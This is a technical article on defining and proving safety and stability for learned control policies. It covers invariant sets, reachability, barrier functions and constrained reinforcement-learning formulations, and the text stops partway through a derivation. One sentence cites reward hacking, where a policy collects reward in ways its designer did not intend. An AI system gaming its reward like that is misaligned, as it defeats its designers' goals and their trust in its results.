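# Safety and stability of learned control policies: definitions, proofs and limits

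## The controlled system and the claim made about it

A control policy is a rule for choosing what to do to a system next, given its current condition. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all follow one. Engineers traditionally derived these rules from equations describing the system. Over the past decade or so, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks as policies, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

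People who want to rely on such a policy usually ask whether the system it controls is safe and stable. A safe system never enters a forbidden condition, and a stable one settles at a target and stays near it. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, illustrates the difference with an oven, which is safe if its temperature never reaches 400°F and stable if the temperature converges to the desired 200°F. Neither property implies the other. An oven that stays cold is safe but not stable, because it never reaches 200°F. One that overshoots to 450°F before settling at 200°F is stable but not safe, and the overshoot may have damaged its components.

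### State, action, policy and closed loop

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment. For a pole hinged on a cart, these are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The list must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, calls this the Markov property. Real sensors often don't provide all of this information. A designer can then estimate the state from the measurements, or treat a window of recent measurements and actions as the state. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes both practices.

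The action is what the controller applies, such as a force or a voltage. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action, written x⁺ = f(x, u). A policy π is a function from states to actions; "controller" means the same thing. Putting the policy into the dynamics gives

x⁺ = f(x, π(x)),

which has no free input left. This is the closed loop, and claims about safety and stability are claims about it. The network's weights alone do not settle the matter, since the same network might balance one pole and drop a heavier one. From a starting state x₀ the closed loop produces a trajectory: x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁ and so on.

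The literature also uses other words for these things. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas lists some equivalents: an agent is a controller, an environment is a system, and an episode is a trajectory of finitely many steps. Maximising rewards in reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising costs in control, because a reward is a cost with the sign changed.

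### A running example

One system is small enough to compute by hand:

x⁺ = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The state is a single number and the target is 0. With u = 0 the state doubles at every step, so the policy has to push back, and the bound on u limits how hard it can push. The constraint set, meaning the allowed states, is |x| ≤ 1.5. The policy is

u = −sat(1.8x),

where sat clips its argument to the interval from −1 to 1. For |x| up to 5/9, about 0.556, no clipping occurs and the closed loop is x⁺ = 2x − 1.8x = 0.2x, so the state shrinks to a fifth at each step. For larger positive x the policy pushes with full force and x⁺ = 2x − 1 (negative states mirror this). A start at 0.9 gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.04 and so on towards 0. A start at 1.1 gives 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, which is outside the constraint set at the third step. At exactly 1 the push cancels the growth and the state stays where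 it is.

This policy is a neural network, if a tiny one. The most common artificial neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the identity

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

It is easy to check. Below −1 both neurons output 0, which leaves −1. Between −1 and 1 the first outputs z + 1 and the second 0, which leaves z. Above 1 the sum is (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1. Setting z = 1.8x and changing the sign gives

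u = −ReLU(1.8x + 1) + ReLU(1.8x − 1) + 1.

That is a network with two hidden neurons. Both neurons have an input weight of 1.8, their biases are 1 and −1, their output weights are −1 and 1, and the output bias is 1. Nobody trained the network, but a proof about a closed loop does not depend on how the weights were chosen.

The example also shows why the policy has to read the state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts closed-loop control with open-loop control, in which the controller plays back a fixed list of actions. Suppose someone computes that list for a starting state of 0.5, but the true starting state is 0.51. The gap of 0.01 doubles at every step and reaches 1.28 after seven steps. Under the policy above, the same gap shrinks to a fifth of its previous size at every step.

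### Two ways to write the dynamics

Real systems do not follow a formula exactly, and the two fields write the remainder differently. Vernade and colleagues, whose tutorial has authors from both communities, set the notations side by side. A control theorist typically writes a deterministic map plus a disturbance w, which stands for wind, friction or anything else that the map leaves out:

x⁺ = f(x, u) + w.

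A reinforcement learning researcher writes a transition probability, a distribution from which the next state comes:

x⁺ ~ p(· | x, u).

Suppose that w in the running example is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 0.5 the policy applies u = −0.9, the map gives 0.1 before noise, and the next state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. This uniform distribution is the transition probability for that state and action. Describing a system by a map with noise is equivalent to describing it by transition probabilities, provided that the noise is independent from step to step and may enter the map in any way, not only by addition. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) states this equivalence for the general form x⁺ = F(x, u, w).

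The translation fails in one common case, when an engineer knows only that w lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and not how often each value occurs. The dynamics then give a set of possible next states but no distribution over them. Robust model predictive control works from this kind of bound. Model predictive control uses a model at every step to plan several actions ahead, applies the first and plans again. The robust kind, as Reiter and colleagues explain, considers every trajectory that the assumptions allow. Such a bound supports claims about every disturbance within it but gives no basis for assigning probabilities.

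### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward r, a number attached to each step. The training program looks for a policy that makes the total reward large, and it usually weights later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy π is the expected discounted total from a given state:

V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is weighted by about 0.35. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite, but it can also make an unstable policy optimal.

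In the running example, let the reward be −x², which falls as the state moves away from the target. If the system starts at x, within 5/9 of the target, its state after k steps is 0.2ᵏx, and the discounted sum of rewards is V(x) = −x²/(1 − 0.04γ). For γ = 0.9 and x = 0.5, this is −0.2593. Adding the immediate reward, −0.25, to 0.9 times V(0.1), the value of the next state, gives the same number. This relation between the value of a state and the value of its successor is the Bellman equation, and most training methods are based on it.

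Vernade and colleagues illustrate training on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, using the soft actor-critic algorithm. One network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value of taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. The actor outputs a mean and a spread for each joint's torque, and the program draws the action at random from that bell curve so that it tries different actions. The simulator returns a reward r and the next state, and the program stores the transition in a memory that holds up to 100,000 of them. At each step, the program picks 256 stored transitions and moves the critic's estimate for (x, u) towards r plus γ times its estimate for the next state and action. It then adjusts the actor to make actions with high estimated values more likely. After about 200,000 steps, the robot ran and its performance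 levelled off. The program never needed a formula for the dynamics, which is why researchers call such methods model-free.

Three features of this procedure matter for anyone who wants a guarantee. First, it maximises an average over the starting states, the randomness of the dynamics and the randomness of the policy. Second, the maximisation is only approximate. Vernade and colleagues note that the critic's update can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic have no convergence guarantee. Third, the objective does not represent constraints separately from reward. In the textbook's pole-balancing task, for instance, dropping the pole is simply a reward of −1. A designer has to express safety requirements in the reward, and the policy may still violate them during learning. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods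 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add the risk of reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way its designer did not intend.

### What each field puts first

Control theorists, by contrast, have usually assumed a model, perhaps with a few unknown parameters, and put stability before performance. They do so because a controller that is optimal for its model can lose stability when the real system differs slightly. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, for example, is the optimal controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise, a quadratic cost and imperfect measurements. A simpler version that reads the full state was known to tolerate model errors of 6 decibels in gain (a factor of two) and 60 degrees in phase. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) proved that the LQG regulator has no guaranteed margins, using a counterexample with only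 two state variables.

Vernade and colleagues trace the difference in priorities to the settings in which the two fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed on simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times without damage, and its researchers judge a method by its benchmark scores and how well it scales. Control developed on physical plants, and its researchers expect a mathematical certificate of stability or safety. Each standard suits its setting. A benchmark score is weak grounds for running a policy on a physical plant such as a reactor, but a certificate is also of little use if the tractable model behind it omits important features of the plant.

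The survey by Reiter and colleagues compares reinforcement learning with model predictive control and finds advantages in both. Model predictive control has a strong stability theory and includes constraints in its formulation. Reinforcement learning accepts almost any input, including camera images, needs a model only for offline simulation, and computes its actions quickly once trained. Where a good model existed, most of the published comparisons favoured model predictive control, with costs under 4 per cent lower in two studies and 16 per cent lower in a third, but the learned policy won in real-world drone racing.

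One experiment in the tutorial shows a weakness in both the learned policy and the classical adaptive controller. After training the Half-Cheetah policy, Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might, and the fixed policy's performance dropped sharply. The robot ran well again when they added a classical adaptive controller, which retunes itself as the joints change. But they had to alter the controller's update rule to make it work on a robot with foot contacts, and the altered rule no longer has the guarantees that hold for linear systems.

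The term "model-free" can also mislead. Most such methods train on a simulator, which is a model even if the training algorithm has no access to its internals. Someone checking the finished policy often can inspect them. Vernade and colleagues conclude that the two fields differ in assumptions and priorities but share the same underlying problem.

### The parts of a checkable claim

Test runs show how a policy behaved on the trajectories tested. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that testing cannot rule out rare failures, and that small errors can compound over a long run even when each decision looks sound. Checking a policy beyond the tested trajectories requires a claim precise enough to be true or false. The survey gives the example of a robot that navigates among obstacles in a known environment with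 deterministic dynamics. The claim is that, from every state in a given starting set, the robot is not in a collision state at any time t ≥ 0.

Anyone making such a claim must specify six things. The table lists them for the running example and for a pendulum benchmark from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), a paper on checking networks in closed loop.

| Part | Running example | Pendulum benchmark |
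|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, including the policy | x⁺ = 2x + u, u = −sat(1.8x) | pendulum equations in steps of 0.05 seconds; network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons |
| Disturbances | none | none |
| Starting states | x from −0.9 to 0.9 | angle from 1.0 to 1.2, angular velocity from 0 to 0.2 |
| Horizon | unlimited | 20 steps, or one second |
| Property | x stays between −1.5 and 1.5 | angle between 0 and 1 from step 10 onwards |
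| Strength | always | always |

The claim in the middle column is true, because 2x − 1 is smaller than x whenever x is below 1, so the state moves towards the target from every such start. Small changes to the entries can make the claim false. For a start at 1.1, it holds for two steps and fails at the third. For a start at 0.98, it holds without disturbances, but outward disturbances of up to 0.05 at every step could take the state through 1.01, 1.07, 1.19 and 1.43 to 1.91.

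The dynamics entry needs as much care as the others. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates verification tools on nine benchmarks that originally described motion in continuous time. It discretizes them with the forward Euler method, which computes the next state as the current state plus the step length times the current rate of change. One benchmark, with twelve state variables, requires a position coordinate and three attitude angles to stay between −1 and 1 for 20 steps of length 0.1. A proof of that requirement applies to the Euler approximation, and extending it to the continuous motion requires a further argument about the approximation error.

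The last entry, strength, is the easiest to leave out. Suppose the running example starts at a point chosen uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The trajectory then stays in the constraint set for all time with probability two thirds, since it does so exactly when it starts from −1 to 1, but the claim that it always stays there is false. After one step, the average distance from the target is 0.69, well within the limit of 1.5, although one trajectory in six has already left the constraint set.

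## Safety as staying inside a set of allowed states for all time

In classical control, a closed loop is safe if none of its trajectories ever leaves the constraint set. Let C be the constraint set, X₀ the set of starting states and W the set of disturbances that the claim admits. The loop is safe if

x_k lies in C for every start x₀ in X₀, every disturbance sequence w₀, w₁, … from W, and every step k ≥ 0.

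A single initial state and a single admissible disturbance sequence can make the safety claim false, however improbable they are. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) applies the same definition to learned policies.

### Allowed states from which no policy can recover

An allowed state can still be unsafe, because the system may later leave the allowed set whatever the controller does. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the state 1.2 is allowed, but even u = −1 at every step leads to 1.4 and then to 1.8, beyond the limit of 1.5. In general, u = −1 takes a state 1 + d to 1 + 2d, so the excess over 1 doubles at every step. Even a start at 1.001 leaves the allowed set at the ninth step. Better training would not help, because the bound on u is part of the system.

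Anything with momentum has the same problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves along a line towards a wall. The state is the robot's distance p from the wall and its velocity v, which is negative when it approaches. The action is an acceleration u of at most ū in either direction. The robot needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop, which is 10 metres if it moves at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A robot 8 metres from the wall at this speed has not hit the wall yet, but it will do so at about 4.5 metres per second even with full braking.

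### Invariant sets

A safety proof therefore uses a set S inside C that trajectories never leave. S is invariant (or forward invariant) for a closed loop if f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S. It is controlled invariant if every x in S has an admissible action u such that f(x, u) lies in S. With disturbances, S is robustly controlled invariant if every x in S has an admissible action that keeps the next state in S for every w in W.

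*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes controlled invariance, which requires that some controller can keep the state in a set, from invariance, which requires that the particular controller in use does so. A controlled invariant set may therefore not be invariant under a learned policy. In the running example, the interval from −1 to 1 is controlled invariant, and the policy u = −sat(1.8x) makes it invariant. Under the weaker policy u = −sat(0.9x), states in that interval follow x⁺ = 1.1x, so every trajectory that starts there, except at 0, eventually leaves the constraint set.

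A closed loop is safe from X₀ exactly when some invariant set S contains X₀ and lies inside C. Given such a set, every trajectory from X₀ starts in S, stays in S and so stays in C. Conversely, if the loop is safe, the set of all states that trajectories from X₀ visit is invariant, contains X₀ and lies inside C. For the claim about starts between −0.9 and 0.9, the interval [−1, 1] serves as S, which proves safety for all time without simulation.

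The largest controlled invariant set inside C is called the maximal safe set, or viability kernel. In the running example it is [−1, 1], because full push can hold the state at 1 but no allowed input can hold it farther out. A disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.1 shrinks the set to [−0.9, 0.9]. At 0.9, full push and the worst disturbance give 1.8 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the state stays where it is. Above that point, the excess over 0.9 doubles as before.

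For a disturbance bound d, the same calculation gives [−(1 − d), 1 − d], but only up to d = 0.5. When d = 0.6, a robustly controlled invariant set could reach no further than 0.4 on either side of zero, a width of 0.8. The disturbance alone spreads the next state over a width of 1.2, so no such set exists. If the controller can measure w before it chooses u, however, it can keep the state in [−0.4, 0.4], because 2x + w is then at most 1.4 in size and a push of up to 1 brings it back into the interval. A robust safety claim should therefore specify whether the controller measures the disturbance before it acts.

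### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the maximal safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game between the control, which steers away from the unsafe states, and the disturbance, which steers towards them. The disturbance may depend on the control's present choice but not on later ones. The game allows this because a guarantee has to cover the worst wind within the bounds for the action chosen, even though real wind does not react to a controller.

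The method replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. Let c(x) be the margin by which a state satisfies the constraint, here c(x) = 1.5 − |x|. Start with V₀ = c and repeat

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of min over w of V_k(x⁺) }.

V_k(x) is then the smallest margin over the next k steps if both players play optimally, and the controller can stay in C for k steps exactly when V_k(x) ≥ 0. Without disturbances, the states that pass this test in the running example are those with |x| up to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, 1.0625 and so on, approaching 1 as k grows. Each of these finite-horizon sets is too large, because it includes states that must eventually leave C. For example, a start at 1.05 passes for three steps but leaves C later, whatever the controller does.

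In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential inequality, written as an equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), c(x) − V } = 0.

The first term describes how the value changes backwards in time, and the second keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. For the robot and the wall, Derajić gives the infinite-horizon solution in closed form. The value is p when the robot is moving away or standing still, and p − v²/(2ū) when it is approaching. The robot at 8 metres has a margin of 8 but a value of −2.

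Few systems have a closed-form solution. The standard solver places a grid over the state space, sets V to c at every grid point, and works backwards in small time steps. At each step it updates V at every point using the slope of V and the best and worst inputs there, then lowers any value that exceeds c. With 100 grid points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per value. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables.

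Splitting a system into smaller subsystems can get past the limit, but only if the system has a suitable structure. Bansal and colleagues describe methods of this kind that gave exact results for quadrotor models with 6 and 10 state variables. Neural networks can avoid the grid, but they only approximate V. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Contract2Reach* on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a system with 40.

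Training these networks can go wrong because the undiscounted equation can have several solutions. If the margin in the running example is clipped so that it never falls below −1, the constant function V = −1, which labels every state unsafe, also satisfies the equation. A discount factor makes the solution unique, but that solution is no longer the true reachability value. Lee and colleagues instead make the solution unique through the way they discretize the problem.

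A network can also mislabel an unsafe state as safe. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by training on the lower of two estimates. Derajić prevents this error for states inside represented obstacles. Since V never exceeds the margin c, the network learns only the non-negative difference c − V, and the program subtracts this from a directly computed distance to the obstacles. A state outside the obstacles, such as that of the robot 8 metres from the wall, can still be mislabelled as safe.

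### Barrier functions

A barrier function proves invariance without computing the maximal safe set. In discrete time, a function h is a barrier function for a closed loop if, for some fixed number a between 0 and 1,

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and
- h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

If h(x) ≥ 0, the third condition gives h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)h(x) ≥ 0. By induction, h stays non-negative along every trajectory from X₀, so none of these trajectories reaches an unsafe state, where h is negative. With disturbances, the third condition must hold for every w in W. Sign conventions vary, and *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the safe states where the function is at most zero.

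For the running example, h(x) = 1 − |x| works. Where the policy applies full force, x⁺ = 2x − 1 and h(x⁺) = 2h(x). Closer to the target, each step shrinks the state to a fifth of its value, so h rises there too.

A control barrier function is not tied to a particular policy, so the third condition requires only that each state has an admissible action that satisfies the inequality. Such a function describes a controlled invariant set, and any policy that always picks one of these actions makes the set invariant. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, prove that a more general inequality, which lets the permitted decrease vary from state to state, is necessary as well as sufficient. The most permissive form of this inequality requires only that every safe state has an action leading to another safe state, which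 is the definition of controlled invariance.

In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate of change of h:

for every x there is an admissible u with ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Take α(h) = ah with a > 0 and a policy that satisfies the inequality everywhere. The derivative of e^{at}h(x(t)) is e^{at}(ḣ + ah), which is at least zero. Hence h(x(t)) ≥ e^{−at}h(x(0)), and a trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it.

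*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary h = 0, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Some later versions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which also makes every smaller set h ≥ b invariant and prevents the system from moving closer to the boundary. The modern condition lets h decrease inside the set, but limits how fast it can decrease more tightly as the system nears the boundary.

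Nagumo's theorem does not hold in discrete time, where the state can jump over the boundary. Suppose a network reproduces u = −sat(1.8x) except in a narrow region around 0.8, where it outputs +1. Its output is correct at the boundary points −1 and 1, but a state at 0.8 moves to 2.6 in one step, so a discrete-time check has to cover the interior as well as the boundary.

The infinite-horizon value function V connects reachability to barrier functions. Inside the maximal safe set, wherever V has a gradient, some action keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the barrier condition for every choice of α. Derajić treats V only as a candidate barrier function in general, because it can have kinks where the gradient does not exist. V has no kinks in the robot and wall example, where p − v²/(2ū) is the distance left to the wall after the robot brakes to a stop at full strength.

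### When the actuators are too weak

These definitions depend heavily on the requirement that the action be admissible. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which merely excludes the unsafe states, from a valid one, for which someone has shown that an action within the real limits satisfies the condition at every state of the claimed set. The obvious candidate is often the constraint itself, which in the running example is h(x) = 1.5 − |x|. With a = 0.9, the state 1.2 satisfies the condition because h is 0.3 there and full push brings it to 0.1, above the required 0.03. But at the next state, 1.4, even the best action gives h = −0.3, which violates the condition. A controller that checked the condition at each step would therefore find no problem until 1.4, when no action could keep the system within the allowed states.

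The distance p is a poor candidate for the robot for the same reason. Its rate of change is v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so in a given state either every action satisfies the condition or none does.

Lin and colleagues separate two causes of this failure. The set may not be controlled invariant, in which case no barrier function for it can exist and the designer needs a smaller set or a stronger actuator. Or the set may be controlled invariant but the chosen h or α unsuitable. Their example of the second cause, with one parameter set to 1, is ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ 1/4 and the safe set [−1, 1]. This set is controlled invariant because at ±1 the first term vanishes and the control can push the state inwards. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h/2, some admissible action satisfies the condition at every state in the set, but with α(h) = h/4, no admissible action satisfies it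 where |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83.

At a fixed state inside the set, with h also fixed, a larger α(h) only loosens the inequality. Kim's warning that a steep α makes the condition harder to satisfy is therefore wrong in that case, but it does hold for a common construction in which the gain becomes part of the barrier function. A designer can replace p with h = v + κp so that the acceleration appears in the condition, which limits the approach speed to κ times the distance. On the boundary v = −κp, the condition requires an acceleration of at least κ²p away from the wall. If acceleration is limited to 5 metres per second squared, the requirement cannot be met beyond 5 metres from the wall for κ = 1, or beyond 20 metres for κ = 0.5.

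Constraints can also conflict. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives an example of a state where no admissible input satisfies two barrier conditions at once, and adds a third barrier to exclude such states. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) trains a function that removes irrecoverable states from the safe set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the computational problem of checking that a trained network meets the barrier condition at every state.

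Ames and colleagues describe a simpler way to obtain a valid function. The designer chooses a fallback policy and defines h(x) as the smallest margin along its trajectory from x. Under mild conditions, h is a control barrier function, and the fallback policy satisfies the condition throughout the safe set. This set may be smaller than necessary. If the fallback policy brakes at half strength, a robot approaching the wall at 10 metres per second must be at least 20 metres away to be in the set, although 10 metres would be enough with full braking.

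If the barrier condition holds outside the safe set too, a policy that satisfies it drives the state back after an unexpected push moves it out. Actuator limits can also prevent this recovery. In the running example, no policy can return the state from beyond ±1, because its distance past ±1 at least doubles at each step.

The difficulty disappears for systems whose state doesn't change when u = 0, such as x⁺ = x + u, because every set is controlled invariant for them. Kim argues that some published demonstrations of safe control use only such systems. Those demonstrations are weak evidence for a method advertised for robots with inertia.

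### Safety without stability, and stability without safety

Ames and colleagues connect safety and stability using the distinction between safety and liveness from the study of computer programs, where Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. Convergence to a target is a liveness property. A finite trajectory that reaches an unsafe state disproves safety, but no finite trajectory can disprove convergence, because the state might still converge later.

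As with the oven, neither property implies the other in the running example. Under the policy u = −sat(x), the closed loop is x⁺ = x for every state from −1 to 1. The state stays where it started, so the loop is safe from all of these starts but converges to 0 only from 0. Conversely, if we use the original policy u = −sat(1.8x) and an obstacle makes the states from 0.3 to 0.5 unsafe, the state still converges to 0 from every start strictly between −1 and 1. But from 0.7 it moves to 0.4, inside the obstacle, and then to 0.08.

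Jin and colleagues therefore define safety and goal-reaching separately. A policy is safe if no trajectory from the initial set reaches the unsafe set. It is goal-reaching if the distance to a goal set stays below a bound that depends on the initial distance and falls to zero over time. They train a barrier function for safety and a Lyapunov-like function for goal-reaching, and prove that a policy has both properties if both functions are valid.

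Other researchers prove safety through stability alone. A Lyapunov function decreases along trajectories, so if its value starts at or below b, it never exceeds b. If all the states with a value of at most b are allowed, they form a safe set. The argument is sound, but Jin and colleagues call it conservative. Ames and colleagues attribute this to its making every smaller level set invariant as well, although safety requires only that the system stay inside the outermost one.

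Using a Lyapunov function to prove safety can make the safe set smaller. Suppose that the robot's target is a point 10 metres from the wall and that the Lyapunov function is quadratic. Its level sets are ellipses centred on the target, so any that stay clear of the wall extend at most 20 metres from the wall. A robot at rest 25 metres from the wall is in no danger but lies outside all of these sets.

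Requiring a Lyapunov function to decrease also rules out safe policies. The policy u = −sat(x) keeps [−1, 1] invariant, but no Lyapunov function can decrease along a trajectory that stays at one state. Similarly, a patrol robot that circles a building forever is safe as long as it avoids the walls, but it never settles at a target.

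## How reinforcement learning states safety constraints, and what each permits

A classical safety claim is false if a single trajectory leaves the constraint set. Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and requires only that the average cost stay below a limit, which a policy can achieve while regularly entering unsafe states. A paper's claim that a learned policy "satisfies its safety constraint" can refer to at least eight different conditions.

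### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more conditions on the policy, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet them. Usually the condition is an upper limit d, called the budget, on the expected total of a cost c(x, u), which is a number attached to each step, like the reward. If the cost is 1 at unsafe steps and 0 elsewhere, the total is the number of unsafe steps.

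A designer could instead subtract a penalty for violations from the reward, but would have to choose the penalty's weight without knowing what violation rate it leads to. The common Lagrangian method adjusts this weight, λ, automatically. It trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the average cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that some fixed weight gives nearly the same optimal reward as the constraint. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a sufficiently flexible class of policies, and at least one policy whose average cost is strictly below the budget. Under these assumptions, a constraint of this kind offers essentially no better trade-offs than a penalty, but it is much easier to specify.

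### Seven formulations

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven conditions. In the table, an episode runs from step 0 to step T, C is the constraint set, γ is the discount factor for costs, and costs lie between 0 and 1. E and P are the average and probability over the starting states, the dynamics and any randomness in the policy.

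| Formulation | Condition | What a policy may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵏc(x_k, u_k)] ≤ d | exceed the budget in some episodes if others stay below it |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵏ·1(x_k not in C)] ≤ d | the same, with slight and severe violations counted alike |
| Joint chance constraint | P(x_k not in C for some k) ≤ δ | be unsafe for any length of time in a share δ of episodes |
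| Expected cost at each step | E[c(x_k, u_k)] ≤ d_k for every k | be unsafe at different steps in different episodes |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(Σ γᵏc(x_k, u_k) ≤ d) = 1 | spend the whole budget in every episode |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P(c(x_k, u_k) ≤ d) = 1 for every k | incur a cost of up to d at every step |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, varying limit | P(c(x_k, u_k) ≤ d_k) = 1 for every k | the same, with a limit that changes, as speed limits do along a road |

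The almost-sure limit at each step is closest to the classical definition. If d is 0 and every unsafe state has a positive cost, trajectories must stay in the constraint set throughout the episode with probability one.

A constraint on expected cumulative cost is much more permissive. In the running example under u = −sat(1.8x), suppose starts are spread uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5 and each step outside this interval costs 1. A third of the trajectories leave the interval permanently, yet with γ = 0.9 and no time limit the expected discounted cost is 2.73, so the policy meets a budget of 3. With an almost-sure constraint, the designer would discover that the problem has no solution, because no policy can keep the state inside the interval from the starts of those trajectories.

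Some definitions don't average over starting states. The benchmark definition in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from every state. The policy above fails this requirement because its discounted cost from a start at 1.5 is 9.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed the effect of averaging over starting states in a simulated double pendulum with deterministic dynamics. They trained policies with a Lagrangian method and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the budget. Both methods met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting states and safety from others. Some trajectories had about the same safety cost as those of a policy trained without any constraint.

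### Equal averages, unequal risks

Suppose one policy takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode, and another takes 100 unsafe steps in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest. Both average one unsafe step per episode, so an expected-cost budget cannot distinguish them. Their violation probabilities are 100% and 1%, so only the second satisfies a joint chance constraint with δ = 5%, while only the first satisfies an almost-sure budget of one unsafe step. Which policy is preferable depends on the harm. The second is better if any contact with an obstacle destroys the robot, but the first is better if each unsafe step adds a little heat to a motor that can tolerate only a few such steps.

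Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the bad episodes specifically. At level α, it is the average total cost over the worst 1 − α share of episodes. Sootla and colleagues give the formula

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) },

where X is the total cost of an episode. For the policy with one unsafe step per episode, the CVaR is 1 at every level. For the other policy it is 20 at α = 0.95, because the worst 5% of episodes include the 1% with 100 unsafe steps, and 100 at α = 0.99. At α = 0 it equals the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

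A CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint. If the CVaR at α = 0.95 is at most d, then at most 5% of episodes have a cost above d. If more did, the worst 5% would all have costs above d, and so would their average, which is the CVaR.

A limit on the expected cost at each step can also be misleading. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and exactly one of them, chosen uniformly at random, is unsafe. Each step then has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, yet every episode contains a violation. Paternain and colleagues therefore define safety by the probability that the whole trajectory stays in the safe set, and note that earlier work had considered each step separately.

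### Converting one constraint into another

Reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums of costs, and the probability of at least one violation is not such a sum. The union bound provides a substitute. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(some x_k not in C) ≤ Σ P(x_k not in C) = E[number of unsafe steps].

The joint chance constraint therefore holds if the expected number of unsafe steps, without discounting, is at most δ. For δ = 1% and 500 steps, this condition requires the average probability of being unsafe at a step to be at most 0.00002.

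Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. A policy with 100 unsafe steps in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest exactly meets a 1% chance constraint, but its expected count is 1, a hundred times the permitted 0.01. The two constraints differ because the count includes every unsafe step after the first. If the episode ends at the first violation, the count is 0 or 1, so its expectation equals the violation probability.

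A second conversion turns a cumulative constraint into one on each step, by keeping track of the budget that remains. Sootla and colleagues start with z₀ = d and update

z_{k+1} = (z_k − c_k)/γ,

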